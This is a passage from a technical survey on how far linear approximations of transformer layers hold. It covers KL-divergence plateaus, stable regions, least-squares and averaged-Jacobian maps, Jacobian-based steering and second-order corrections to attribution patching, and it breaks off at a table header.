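The averages E and the variance weight each token by its probability under p. The approximation holds for small t and has no term proportional to t, so the curve always has zero slope at t = 0. For large t, the token with the largest δ dominates the first term, and the divergence grows linearly with t.

With two equally likely tokens, the formula reduces to log cosh(t/2), where t is the change in the difference between their logits:

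| Change in logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.434 |
| 4 | 1.325 |
| 8 | 3.307 |

The logits in this example are perfectly linear in t, yet the KL divergence looks like a plateau followed by a steady climb. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, describe their KL curves in almost the same way, as an initial plateau and then a more linear increase. A threshold on KL divergence can also suggest a plateau when the response is linear. Heimersheim and Mendel suggested placing the edge of a plateau where KL divergence reaches 0.5, but in the two-token example a completely linear response reaches that value at a logit change of 2.2.

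The comparison with random starting points avoids part of this objection because both curves use the same measure. It shows that GPT-2 responds less to perturbations around real activations than around random ones, but a linear response with a smaller slope could also explain that difference. Testing for nonlinearity requires a measure that increases linearly with perturbation size when the response is linear.

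### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used such a measure in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They moved in a straight line from one prompt's activations after the first layer to another's, and recorded how far the final residual stream vector moved from its starting point. If the response were linear, this distance would be proportional to the fraction of the path covered. They tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the result is not specific to GPT-2.

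For pairs with different likely continuations, the distance stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then levelled off. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". For similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost linearly in the smallest Qwen2 model. In larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller.

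Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. In untrained models, the curves for unrelated prompts were close to straight lines. The curves became steeper in the middle with more training, and they were steeper in larger models than in smaller ones. When they changed the residual stream of Qwen2-1.5B after layer 7 instead of layer 1, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

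Normalization explains part of this shape. The midpoint between two activations of equal length is shorter than either, so the direction changes fastest there. For perpendicular activations, the direction changes twice as fast at the midpoint as at either end. This would bend the curve slightly into an S but would not produce long flat regions with a sudden jump between them.

In 2025, researchers traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. They moved between two prompts' activations along an arc, which avoids the shortening at the midpoint of a straight path. Freezing the output of every attention layer at its average over the path had little effect on the plateaus, but freezing the MLP outputs in the same way eliminated them. Attention had also been a plausible cause, because its softmax saturates when one score is much higher or lower than the others.

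The researchers also tested the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed layer normalization. Its curves were almost identical, so plateaus don't require normalization. But other parts of the model may have taken over normalization's role during the fine-tuning after its removal, so normalization may still contribute to the plateaus in ordinary models.

Freezing an MLP's output removes its linear response as well as its curvature, so a more precise test would replace each MLP with its linear approximation at the start of the path and see whether the plateaus disappear. The same researchers did find more direct signs of curvature. A linear MLP would have the same Jacobian everywhere on the path, but the overall size of the MLP Jacobians was low on the plateaus and rose sharply at the boundary between them. Neurons also switched on or off at a higher rate at the boundary,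 relative to how far the MLP's input had moved.

Janiak and colleagues compared the two ends of such paths in Qwen2-0.5B and found that hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer had changed sign, although the output seemed to cross only one boundary. The jump is therefore not caused by a single gate crossing its threshold. Most of the sign changes must have had little effect on the output, or effects that largely cancelled.

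### What plateaus say about features

Heimersheim and Mendel designed their experiments to test a theory about superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Overlapping features interfere, so a network would need to suppress small amounts of this noise. A random perturbation would spread thinly over many features, so its effect on each would be small enough for the network to suppress.

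One commenter objected that superposition isn't necessary to explain plateaus. A model that answers correctly must give similar outputs for inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways, so its output will be stable around real activations. Training doesn't require the same stability around random vectors. If the model also reads information along particular directions, a random change will affect each of them only slightly.

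The experimenter agreed that the results don't show whether a model uses superposition, but replied that correct behaviour doesn't explain how the network achieves this stability. Some mechanism, such as the thresholds in ReLU-like activation functions, must still shrink small disturbances as they pass through the layers. The freezing experiment is consistent with both this reply and the commenter's view of why training would produce such a mechanism.

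Another objection concerns the perturbation directions. Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving towards another real activation changed GPT-2's prediction sooner than moving towards a random vector, and took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to feature directions. Lee and Heimersheim later judged these baselines flawed. The step from an activation x to a target y is y − x, so it removes some of the original activation as well as adding some of the target.

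They therefore tested directions given by the difference between two unrelated activations, which leaves out the original activation. With about 2 million tokens at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, these directions changed the prediction less than the earlier directions did. Differences between real activations now had nearly the same effect as differences between covariance-matched random vectors. Heimersheim has since noted on the 2024 post that he is less confident in its result about sensitive directions.

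This correction doesn't remove the difference between real and random starting points, because that comparison doesn't depend on real directions being special. It also matters less for the rotations at constant length, because every rotation by the same angle reduces the original component by the same amount, whatever the direction.

Direction still has a large effect after the correction. Purely random directions, which treat every dimension alike, changed the prediction less than covariance-matched directions did, and less than the feature directions of every sparse autoencoder that Lee and Heimersheim tested. For some autoencoders, the covariance-matched directions changed the prediction as much as the feature directions or more. Purely random noise is therefore a poor guide to the effects of patches and steering vectors, as in the earlier single-layer example.

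### Reconciling the measurements

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they record. Most of the measures can give the result expected of a linear response even when the response is not linear:

| Quantity recorded | Result for a linear response | What can give the same result without linearity |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error of the whole output vector | Zero at every size | Nothing |
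| Difference between two logits | A straight line | Errors that leave this difference unchanged |
| Length of the change | Proportional to the size | A change that turns as it grows |
| KL divergence | A flat start, then a rise | A real threshold |
| Text from the most likely tokens | No change, then a different token | Almost any response |

Differences in direction matter most in the third row. If the true change has the predicted length but points 60° away from the prediction, the relative error is 100%. The last row describes what Jaca and colleagues saw when they generated text from slightly different starting points. In roughly 90% of pairs, the model chose identical tokens at first, while the small difference persisted in its activations. Then one token differed, and the two runs quickly diverged.

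The size of the change explains more of the disagreement. Jaca and colleagues found nearly proportional responses to changes just above the limits of FP16, and Patrawala and colleagues found errors of about 5% for changes that were probably a few percent of the residual stream. Plateaus and stable regions involve much larger changes, up to the full distance between two activations. A derivative can accurately predict the response to a small change but miss most of the response to a large one.

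In the GPT-2 Large experiments, plateaus also became flatter and their boundaries sharper as more layers separated the change from the measurement. Small nonlinearities in each layer can compound across layers. If every layer increases the separation between nearby activations at a boundary by 10%, 30 layers increase it by a factor of about 17. The output can therefore jump abruptly even when the error in one layer is only a few percent.

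These results suggest that, for a single MLP in a current model, the linear prediction is usually good for changes of about 1% of the stream and often poor for changes as large as the distance between unrelated activations. Changes between these sizes, which include many patches and steering vectors, are the least well measured. The closest evidence is the ±50% sweep by Patrawala and colleagues, but it includes attention and follows only the direction of the previous layer's contribution at each input.

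## Using one linear map for many inputs

A Jacobian gives the best linear prediction for very small changes around one input, and its error usually grows as the changes get larger. A different linear map could have a smaller average error over a wide range of inputs, even if it isn't exact at any of them. It would also take less compute, because researchers could calculate it once and reuse it on every prompt.

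### Averaged and fitted maps

One way to build such a map is to compute the Jacobian at many inputs and average the results, which gives E[J(x)], where E is the average over inputs. Another is to record the layer's inputs and outputs and choose the matrix B and offset b₀ that make the average squared error of Bx + b₀ as small as possible. This least-squares fit is

B = Cov[f(x), x] Cov[x]⁻¹,  b₀ = E[f(x)] − B E[x],

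where Cov[x] is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Cov[f(x), x] holds the covariance of each output with each input. The fit uses no derivatives, so there is no obvious reason for it to match the averaged Jacobian.

When the inputs follow a normal distribution, however, the two matrices are identical. This follows from Stein's lemma. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z is normal with mean μ, variance σ² and density h(z). The density satisfies (z − μ)h(z) = −σ²h′(z), so integrating by parts gives

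Cov[φ(z), z] = −σ² ∫ φ(z)h′(z) dz = σ² ∫ φ′(z)h(z) dz = σ² E[φ′(z)].

Dividing by the variance σ² shows that the fitted slope equals the average slope. The same argument in many dimensions gives B = E[J(x)] for a whole MLP layer, plain or gated. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) uses the lemma to compute the fit from the layer's weights and the mean and covariance of its inputs, without running the layer on any data.

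### One neuron, three slopes

For a GELU neuron with a normal pre-activation, Belrose and Rigg's formula for the average slope simplifies to

E[GELU′(z)] = Φ(m) + μp(m)/(1 + σ²)^(3/2), with m = μ/√(1 + σ²).

GELU's slope is −0.083 at z = −1, but its average slope over a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1 is +0.130. The local and averaged linear maps therefore predict opposite changes in the output as z increases.

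The average slope also depends on how widely the inputs spread. With the mean still at −1, it is −0.006 for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.364 for a standard deviation of 3. So a neuron has no single average slope that applies to every input distribution.

The next table compares straight-line predictions of the neuron's output over the distribution with variance 1. The "average of tangents" averages both the slopes and the offsets of the tangent lines.

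| Prediction | Slope | Value at z = −1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent at z = −1 | −0.083 | −0.159 (exact) | 0.115 |
| Average of tangents | 0.130 | −0.295 | 0.125 |
| Constant at the mean output | 0 | −0.020 | 0.067 |
| Least-squares fit | 0.130 | −0.020 | 0.050 |

The tangent does worse than a constant. The average of tangents has the best possible slope, but its offset is too low by σ² times the average curvature, because GELU mostly curves upwards here and so lies above its tangents. This error affects predictions of the output itself but cancels in predictions of a change in output.

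Even the best line explains only a quarter of the variance in the neuron's output, and for some moves it is worse than the tangent. When z rises from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1.00. The tangent predicts a change of −0.17 and the averaged slope predicts +0.26, so only the averaged slope has the right sign. When z falls from −1 to −2, the output rises by 0.113. The tangent predicts a rise of 0.083, but the averaged slope predicts a fall of 0.130.

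A linear fit to a gated unit can explain most of the variance and still fail to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose an open unit multiplies its gate a by its linear value b. Let a have mean 3, let b have mean 0, and let them vary independently with standard deviation 1. The least-squares fit is 3b, which explains 90% of the variance. It predicts no response to a change in the gate alone, because the slope with respect to a is b, which averages to zero. But for a given token, raising the gate by 1 changes the output by b, which the local Jacobian predicts exactly.

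### Inputs that are not normal

When the inputs aren't normally distributed, Stein's lemma doesn't apply, and the averaged slope can differ greatly from the fitted one. Take a GELU neuron that is usually off and sometimes strongly on, with z = −3 for 90% of tokens and z = 3 for the rest. Its average slope is 0.09, while the least-squares line passes through both points with a slope of 0.50. The averaged slope predicts less than a fifth of the change when the neuron switches on, because GELU's slope rises almost entirely between the two points, where the average includes no derivatives.

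This case matters in practice because Kong and colleagues found that the neurons whose pre-activations were furthest from a normal distribution were also especially important to perplexity. A linear map avoids the problem only if it is fitted to data that include both states.

### Quadratic fits

Belrose and Rigg also derive least-squares polynomials of higher degree. For the GELU neuron with mean −1 and variance 1, the best quadratic reduces the mean squared error from 0.050 to 0.012. The second-order Taylor prediction from z = −1 has an error of 0.058. A quadratic fit can also capture the bend in ReLU, which a Taylor expansion cannot. Applying Stein's lemma twice shows that the fit's quadratic coefficient is half the average second derivative. For ReLU, this average equals the density of the pre-activation at the corner, so the coefficient is larger when inputs fall near the corner more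 often.

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a small ReLU network trained to recognize handwritten digits. At the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear fit worsened sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept worsening until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit stayed nearly as good. They interpret this as a period in which the network learned mostly quadratic features.

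The linear fit still identified directions that the network relied on. Removing the four most important of these directions from the images lowered the network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten, out of 784 dimensions, reduced it almost to chance, although people could still read the digits.

These results may not carry over to language models. The authors leave transformers to future work, and size is a serious obstacle because a quadratic map with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 34 billion coefficients. Even for the digit images, the exact solution for realistic inputs required too much computation, so they started from the solution for standard normal inputs and improved it by training.

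### Maps fitted to nearby activations

Fitting a separate linear map to each neighbourhood of activations is a compromise between one global fit and a Jacobian. Yoo (2026) did this in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* for small transformers, including DistilGPT2 and Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and for Mamba models, which have no attention. Each map predicts a token's vector after a layer from its vector before the layer, using the 64 most similar vectors as training data. Yoo then replaced the true vector in the model with the prediction and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

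| Regime | Linear map, relative error | Small MLP, relative error | Linear map, KL divergence | Small MLP, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low error | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.0027 | 0.0019 |
| High error | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |

The relative error here is the length of the error divided by the length of the next layer's whole vector, not by the length of the change the layer made. If that change were a fifth as long as the whole vector, a relative error of 0.18 would mean the error was 90% as long as the change.

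In the high-error regime, the small MLP was only slightly more accurate than the linear map, but it changed the model's output only a third as much. The size of the linear map's error correlated strongly with its effect on the output in the low-error regime (rank correlation 0.80) but hardly at all in the high-error regime (0.06).

The table can't show how curved the layers are. Each map takes one token at a time as input, so information that attention brings in from other tokens can also appear as error. With only 64 examples and at least 512 dimensions, a linear map can usually fit all the examples exactly and still predict a new vector badly. The regimes also seem to depend on the linear map's own error, which would make the map look better in the low-error row and worse in the high-error row.

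### Relation decoding

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of averaged Jacobians in language models. The researchers tested whether one linear map per relation could replace the computation that leads from a subject, such as Miles Davis, to an attribute, such as the trumpet. The map takes the residual stream at the subject's last token, usually in a middle layer, and predicts the final vector that determines the next token, so it approximates many attention and MLP layers at once.

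For each of 47 relations, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* averaged the Jacobians and offsets over eight example subjects to get one linear map. It then measured faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model ranked the same token first. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, almost half of the relations had a faithfulness above 60%. Some relations scored far lower. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method tested exceeded 6%, although GPT-J itself gave the correct answer for dozens of companies.

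The averaged Jacobian was too small. Average faithfulness was 0.43 with the Jacobian as computed and 0.59 after multiplying it by 2.25. To measure the shortfall, Hernandez and colleagues compared the true difference between two subjects' outputs with the part of the predicted difference in the same direction. In the four relations they list, the true difference was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as that part. This ratio includes errors in direction as well as length, but a single multiplier can correct only the length.

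They had assumed that the model's departures from linearity, and the derivatives of those departures, average to zero, in which case no multiplier would be needed. They suggest layer normalization as a cause, but normalizing the subject's vector accounts for only part of the shortfall. For two subjects with vectors of equal length and cosine similarity q, this step alone gives a ratio of 2/(1 + q), which is 1.33 at q = 0.5 and reaches 2.5 only at q = −0.2. Later layers also normalize their inputs, so the total effect could be larger.

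Plateaus are another possible explanation. In GPT-2 Large, MLP Jacobians were small around real activations and large at the boundaries between them. If GPT-J behaves similarly, averaging over real subjects would miss the steep regions between them, just as the averaged slope did for the neuron that is either off or strongly on. The reported ratios are consistent with this but don't show where on the path the output changed.

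Faithfulness can also stay high when the linear approximation is inaccurate, because it depends only on which token ranks first. Multiplying the Jacobian by 5 instead of 2.25, which more than doubles every predicted difference between subjects, lowered average faithfulness only from 0.59 to 0.52. With a multiplier of zero, which makes the prediction the same for every subject, it was still 0.17.

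The averaged Jacobian did better than a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples. In a space with thousands of dimensions, eight input-output pairs leave a regression almost entirely undetermined, while each Jacobian describes the response in every direction. Averaging Jacobians is therefore practical when data are scarce, even if a regression with unlimited data would predict better.

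Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same uneven results in OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness was 87.5% for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for people's fathers. They write the scaled map as the average over reference subjects sᵢ of

F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ),

where F is the model's own computation, Jᵢ is its Jacobian at sᵢ, s is the new subject's vector and β is the multiplier. Without a multiplier above 1, they argue, the shared first term dominates and the map gives nearly the same answer for every subject. This agrees with the earlier diagnosis, because the shared term could not drown out the difference between subjects if the predicted difference had the right size.

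They could also predict which relations would have faithful linear maps without using the relation itself. They averaged Jacobians for subjects of one type, such as countries, in the neutral prompt "{} is known for", and checked how highly the resulting map ranked the model's answer for each relation. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. They conclude that a relation is linearly decodable largely when the subject's vector already carries the answer prominently. Faithfulness can also be high because the answers vary little. The relation map for people's universities was more faithful than its low score predicted, but the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects.

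Rohweder and colleagues summarize two other follow-ups. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found higher faithfulness when subjects and objects often appear together in the training text. Valer and colleagues (2026) found that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation.

### An average over unrelated text

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) averages over much more varied inputs. Its "Jacobian lens" for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the derivative of activations near the end of the network with respect to activations at a given layer, averaged over 1,000 passages of text and over the current and all later token positions. The paper compares this lens with the tuned lens, a linear map plus an offset that is trained to predict the model's final output.

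The trained map predicted the next token best at every depth. The averaged Jacobian predicted it worst, behind even applying the model's output layer directly to activations from the middle of the network. But the averaged Jacobian was better at finding directions that affect the output. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, removing its direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other two methods.

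By Stein's lemma, an averaged gradient would match a least-squares fit if the inputs were normally distributed and fully determined the output. Gurnee and colleagues note that activations aren't normal and that the output also depends on other token positions. A fit can reflect correlations between this position and the others, while a derivative measures only the effect of changing this one. The tuned lens also has an offset, which accounts for nearly all of its advantage in early layers. In a single MLP, the input fully determines the output, so the two kinds of map can differ because the inputs aren't normal, but not because of other positions.

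### Jacobians at different prompts

One linear map would work well for many inputs if a layer had nearly the same Jacobian at all of them. Skifstad, Yang and Chou tested this in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) for whole transformer blocks, including attention, at the last token of a prompt. They sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them in pairs.

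A singular value decomposition, J = UΣVᵀ, describes a Jacobian by a set of input directions V, the output directions U to which it sends them, and the factors Σ by which it stretches them. The comparison keeps only the m largest stretch factors and their output directions. For Jacobians W and X, the score is

‖(U_W Σ_W)ᵀ U_X Σ_X‖∗ / (‖Σ_W‖ ‖Σ_X‖),

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 1 means that the leading output directions match and have stretch factors in the same proportions.

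For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about the same concept, it was more consistent across layers and was about 0.5 in the middle. Skifstad and colleagues report similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B.

This alignment doesn't show that the remainder is small. The remainder of a linear prediction is

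R(d) = ∫₀¹ [J(x + td) − J(x)]d dt,

so it depends on how much the whole Jacobian changes along the path. The score ignores overall scale, so J and 2J score 1 although their predictions differ by a factor of two. It also ignores the input directions V, so two Jacobians can score 1 while responding to entirely different changes in the input. In the simplest case, a single GELU neuron, the slopes at z = −1 and z = 1 are −0.083 and 1.083, and the score is still 1.

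A score of 0.8 is not especially high either. The score is an upper limit on the cosine similarity between the leading parts of the two Jacobians. At 0.8, these parts must differ by at least 60% of the size of either one, and at 0.5 by at least 87%. A prediction that uses another prompt's Jacobian could therefore be quite wrong. The remainder for a small change at one prompt could still be small, because the scores compare Jacobians at activations that may be far apart.

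### Correcting the error at each layer

Skifstad and colleagues nevertheless built a steering method that reuses one Jacobian per layer for all prompts. It tolerates some error because it measures the result at every layer and adjusts. At each layer it adds the vector

u = (τ − v·x)Kv

to the last token's residual stream x. Here v is a steering direction of length one, τ is the target for the stream's component along v, and K is a matrix that sets the response. Ordinary steering adds a fixed vector, but this push shrinks as the component approaches its target.

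The linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory, chooses a matrix K for every layer. It treats each layer as linear and minimizes a weighted sum of squared distances from the target and squared pushes, accounting for how later layers transform each push. The Jacobians are computed from the average activations on prompts that show the desired behaviour, and the matrices then stay fixed.

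To analyze the error, the authors consider feedback on the full deviation δₖ from the planned activation at layer k:

δₖ₊₁ = (Aₖ − Kₖ)δₖ + rₖ − εₖ.

Aₖ is the Jacobian, rₖ is the remainder, and εₖ is a correction needed because average activations don't form a real path through the network. If Aₖ alone multiplied deviations by 1.1 per layer, an error of 0.1 would grow to 0.16 after five layers. If feedback reduced the factor to 0.6, the same error would shrink to 0.008, although each layer would also introduce new errors.

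Their bound on the total deviation adds up these contributions, with each remainder limited by ½Lₖ‖δₖ‖². They estimated Lₖ by running the controller on sampled prompts and taking the largest value of 2‖rₖ‖/‖δₖ‖². The measured deviations stayed within the resulting bound at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. This is a useful check of the theory, but the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for other prompts because Lₖ was estimated from a sample.

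An estimate of L from large deviations can also be too low for small ones. When a GELU neuron's input moves from 0 to 10, the remainder is 5, which gives L = 0.1, although the curvature at 0 is 0.80. With L = 0.1, the bound for a move of 0.5 is 0.0125, but the actual remainder is 0.096.

The controller used in practice also measures less than the analysis assumes. It measures only the component along v, so it can't react to errors perpendicular to the steering direction.

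Steering results are weak evidence of how accurate the Jacobians are, because feedback can compensate for inaccurate ones. Skifstad and colleagues compared their method with a simpler feedback controller that has the same targets but uses no Jacobians. In Gemma-2-2B, toxic continuations fell from 4.16% to 0.18% with the Jacobians and to 0.80% without them. In Qwen2.5-32B, they fell from 3.72% to 0.22% with the Jacobians and to 0.28% without them, a difference well within the reported variation. On a test of truthful and informative answers, Gemma-2-2B scored 67.8 with the Jacobians and 58.3 without them, but Llama-3-8B's scores were almost the same, at 63.6 and 63.0.

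## When gradient estimates of patching effects fail

Activation patching measures the effect of a component exactly, but it requires a separate run of the model for each component. Attribution patching replaces these runs with one gradient calculation, so it treats everything between the patched component and the model's output as linear, including all the MLP layers. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* as a fast way to find components worth testing with activation patching.

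### From a patch to a gradient

In Nanda's main example, John and Mary go to a store, and the clean prompt ends with "John gave the bag to". GPT-2 Small should continue it with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. The metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The method then has four steps:

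1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save those too.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric on the corrupted prompt, which gives the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one and take the dot product of the difference with the gradient.

Attribution patching estimates how much the metric would change if the clean activation replaced the corrupted one. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than running each patch separately for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

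The gradient gives the effect of an infinitesimal change to the corrupted run, but the patch moves the activation all the way to its clean value. Nanda justifies using the gradient anyway by arguing that two prompts differing in one detail should produce similar activations. This is more plausible for the output of one head, which is a small part of the residual stream, than for the whole stream at a position where the prompts differ.

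### Large activations and LayerNorm

Nanda's experiments on IOI support this. The estimates were poor for whole residual stream vectors and for the output of the first MLP layer, but good for the outputs of the other layers, for individual heads, and for the queries, keys, values and attention patterns inside heads. Nanda suspects that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 Small acts as an extension of the token embedding. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect later layers to respond smoothly as their input moves from one token's vector to another's.

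The failure for residual stream vectors near the end of the network was surprising because little besides the final LayerNorm separates them from the logits. Nanda attributes it to LayerNorm's derivative, which removes any change along the current vector. This hardly matters when patching one head's output, which is usually almost perpendicular to the stream. But when a patch replaces the whole stream vector, much of the change can lie along the old vector, and the gradient estimate misses that part.

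Suppose a patch just before the final normalization changes the logit difference from −3 to 3. If the old and new vectors have equal length and cosine similarity q, and constant offsets are ignored, the gradient predicts a change of 3 + 3q instead of 6. The error is 5% at a similarity of 0.9 and 25% at 0.5. A difference in length can cause a larger error. If the new vector is 1.5 times as long as the old one and the similarity is 0.9, the predicted change is 8.55, but the true change is still 6 because normalization removes the extra length.

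Nanda suggests treating the normalization scale as a constant, which would make the estimate exact in the equal-length case. But LayerNorm is probably not the main source of error when patching the residual stream in earlier layers, since Baroni and colleagues removed it and attribution patching got no more accurate.

### Saturation and cancellation

Nanda also expected gradient estimates to be inaccurate when a patch moves a nonlinearity from a flat region to a steep one, as when a GELU neuron switches on. Attention has the same problem. If a head gives a token 1% of its attention, raising that token's score by 4.6 brings its share to about 50%, but a linear estimate from the starting derivative gives only 5.6%.

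In their 2024 paper on AtP*, a modified form of attribution patching, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues identified saturated attention as one of two main causes of missed components. To correct for it, they recompute the softmax with the patched query or key and apply the gradient only to the resulting change in attention weights. The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% changes the estimated total to −0.045. AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the estimates, so that a component whose effects cancel still gets a large score.

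Nanda considers a missed component worse than a false alarm, because exact patches can check the components on a shortlist but can't recover those left off it. For example, GPT-2 Small has "backup" heads that take over when another head stops working. Their responses can largely cancel over a full patch but leave a large gradient, which Nanda counts as an advantage because it draws attention to the redundant head.

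Some failures also occur with exact activation patching. If the output changes only when two features change together, patching either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so exact patching misses both.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang set out to measure these errors and correct them. Let M(a) be the metric as a function of the activation a that receives the patch, and let δ be the change the patch makes. Then

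M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ·∇M(a) + ½δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate. H is the Hessian of the metric at a, so it covers every layer between the component and the output, not just one MLP. Φ(δ) is the remainder after the second-order term. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the path of the patch, then |Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6.

Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ from the Hessian at three points on each path. The resulting limit held for 82% of head-prompt combinations in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because three points may miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest.

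Their reliability score compares the second-order term with the estimate itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|δ·∇M(a)|).

The true effect would be a better denominator for the score, but finding it requires running the patch. If Φ is negligible, a score of 0.3 means the estimate is off by 23% of the true effect when the second-order term has the same sign as the estimate, and by 43% when it has the opposite sign. At a score of 1 with opposite signs, the two terms cancel and the patch has almost no effect.

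The score catches most bad estimates but also flags many good ones. On 3,600 measurements of heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%. It flagged 40% of all the components, and about two thirds of the flags were false alarms. A bad estimate scored higher than a good one 70% of the time. When Zhang and Wang grouped components by patch length or by true effect, this figure was above 97% in every quarter except the lowest, so the score works best on the components whose estimates matter most.

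The score depends only on curvature at the starting point, so, like the same comparison for a single neuron, it can miss a large error further along the path. It can also flag an error that second-order terms can't fix, as with the GELU neuron that switches on between z = −3 and z = 1, which has a score of 5.2.

Zhang and Wang can calculate the correction without building H, because they need only the product Hδ. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates the dot product of that gradient with δ to give Hδ. Adding ½δᵀHδ to the original estimate leaves an error of Φ(δ).

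Longer patches need more than one expansion. The multi-step version divides the path into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the Hessian-vector product at the start of each:

estimate = Σₖ [∇M(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)],

where aₖ is the activation at the start of step k. The limit on the error falls to L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), so five steps should make it 25 times smaller.

### What the correction achieved

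Zhang and Wang tested attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, factual completion, and continuing a date range with a later year. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. For the five heads with the largest true effects, they averaged the absolute errors of the estimates and divided by the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
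|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In GPT-2, for example, head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest effect on IOI. Attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th, but the corrected estimate was still only about half the true effect. Such errors can affect whether a head near the cutoff makes a shortlist, but the correction hardly changed the overall ranking.

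In Pythia-410M, a single second-order step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that these patches are too long for one expansion. The second-order term overshoots, as it did for a GELU neuron pushed far from zero. Recomputing the curvature at each of five steps avoids most of the overshoot.

That explains the rise to 47.5%, but not why the error stops falling at 18.0%. If the error had fallen with the square of the number of steps, five steps would have reduced it to about 2%. Zhang and Wang found little benefit beyond ten steps, even though the formula should converge to the exact effect as the number of steps grows.

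### Averaging the Jacobian along the path

An exact identity makes this plateau more puzzling. For an MLP layer f and an input change d, let g(t) = f(x + td), so that g moves from the old output to the new one as t goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, g′(t) = J(x + td)d. Integrating both sides gives

f(x + d) − f(x) = [∫₀¹ J(x + td) dt] d.

The matrix in brackets is the average Jacobian along the path from x to x + d. Multiplied by d, it gives the true change with no remainder, however curved the layer is. (The average belongs to this one path. A different d needs a new average, unlike the Jacobians that Hernandez and colleagues averaged over subjects and then reused.) The same argument applies to a scalar metric:

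M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt.

Integrated gradients approximates this integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points on the path. Attribution patching uses only the gradient at the start. Using the gradient at the midpoint instead removes the second-order error, because the errors that curvature causes on either side of the midpoint cancel to that order.

For the SwiGLU unit whose gate and linear value both rise from 1 to 2, the Jacobian at the start was off by 41%. The Jacobian at the midpoint predicts a rise of 2.788 against a true rise of 2.792, an error of 0.1%. Using the midpoint removes the error caused by the gate and the value changing together.

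The slope at a single midpoint gives a poor estimate for a neuron that switches on late in the move. For the GELU neuron moving from −3 to 1, it predicts a change of −0.333, while the true change is 0.845. Averaging slopes at more points quickly reduces this error. The next table compares the multi-step correction with averaging slopes at the midpoints of equal steps, counting each second-order step as two backward passes.

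| Backward passes | Multi-step correction | Averaged midpoint slopes |
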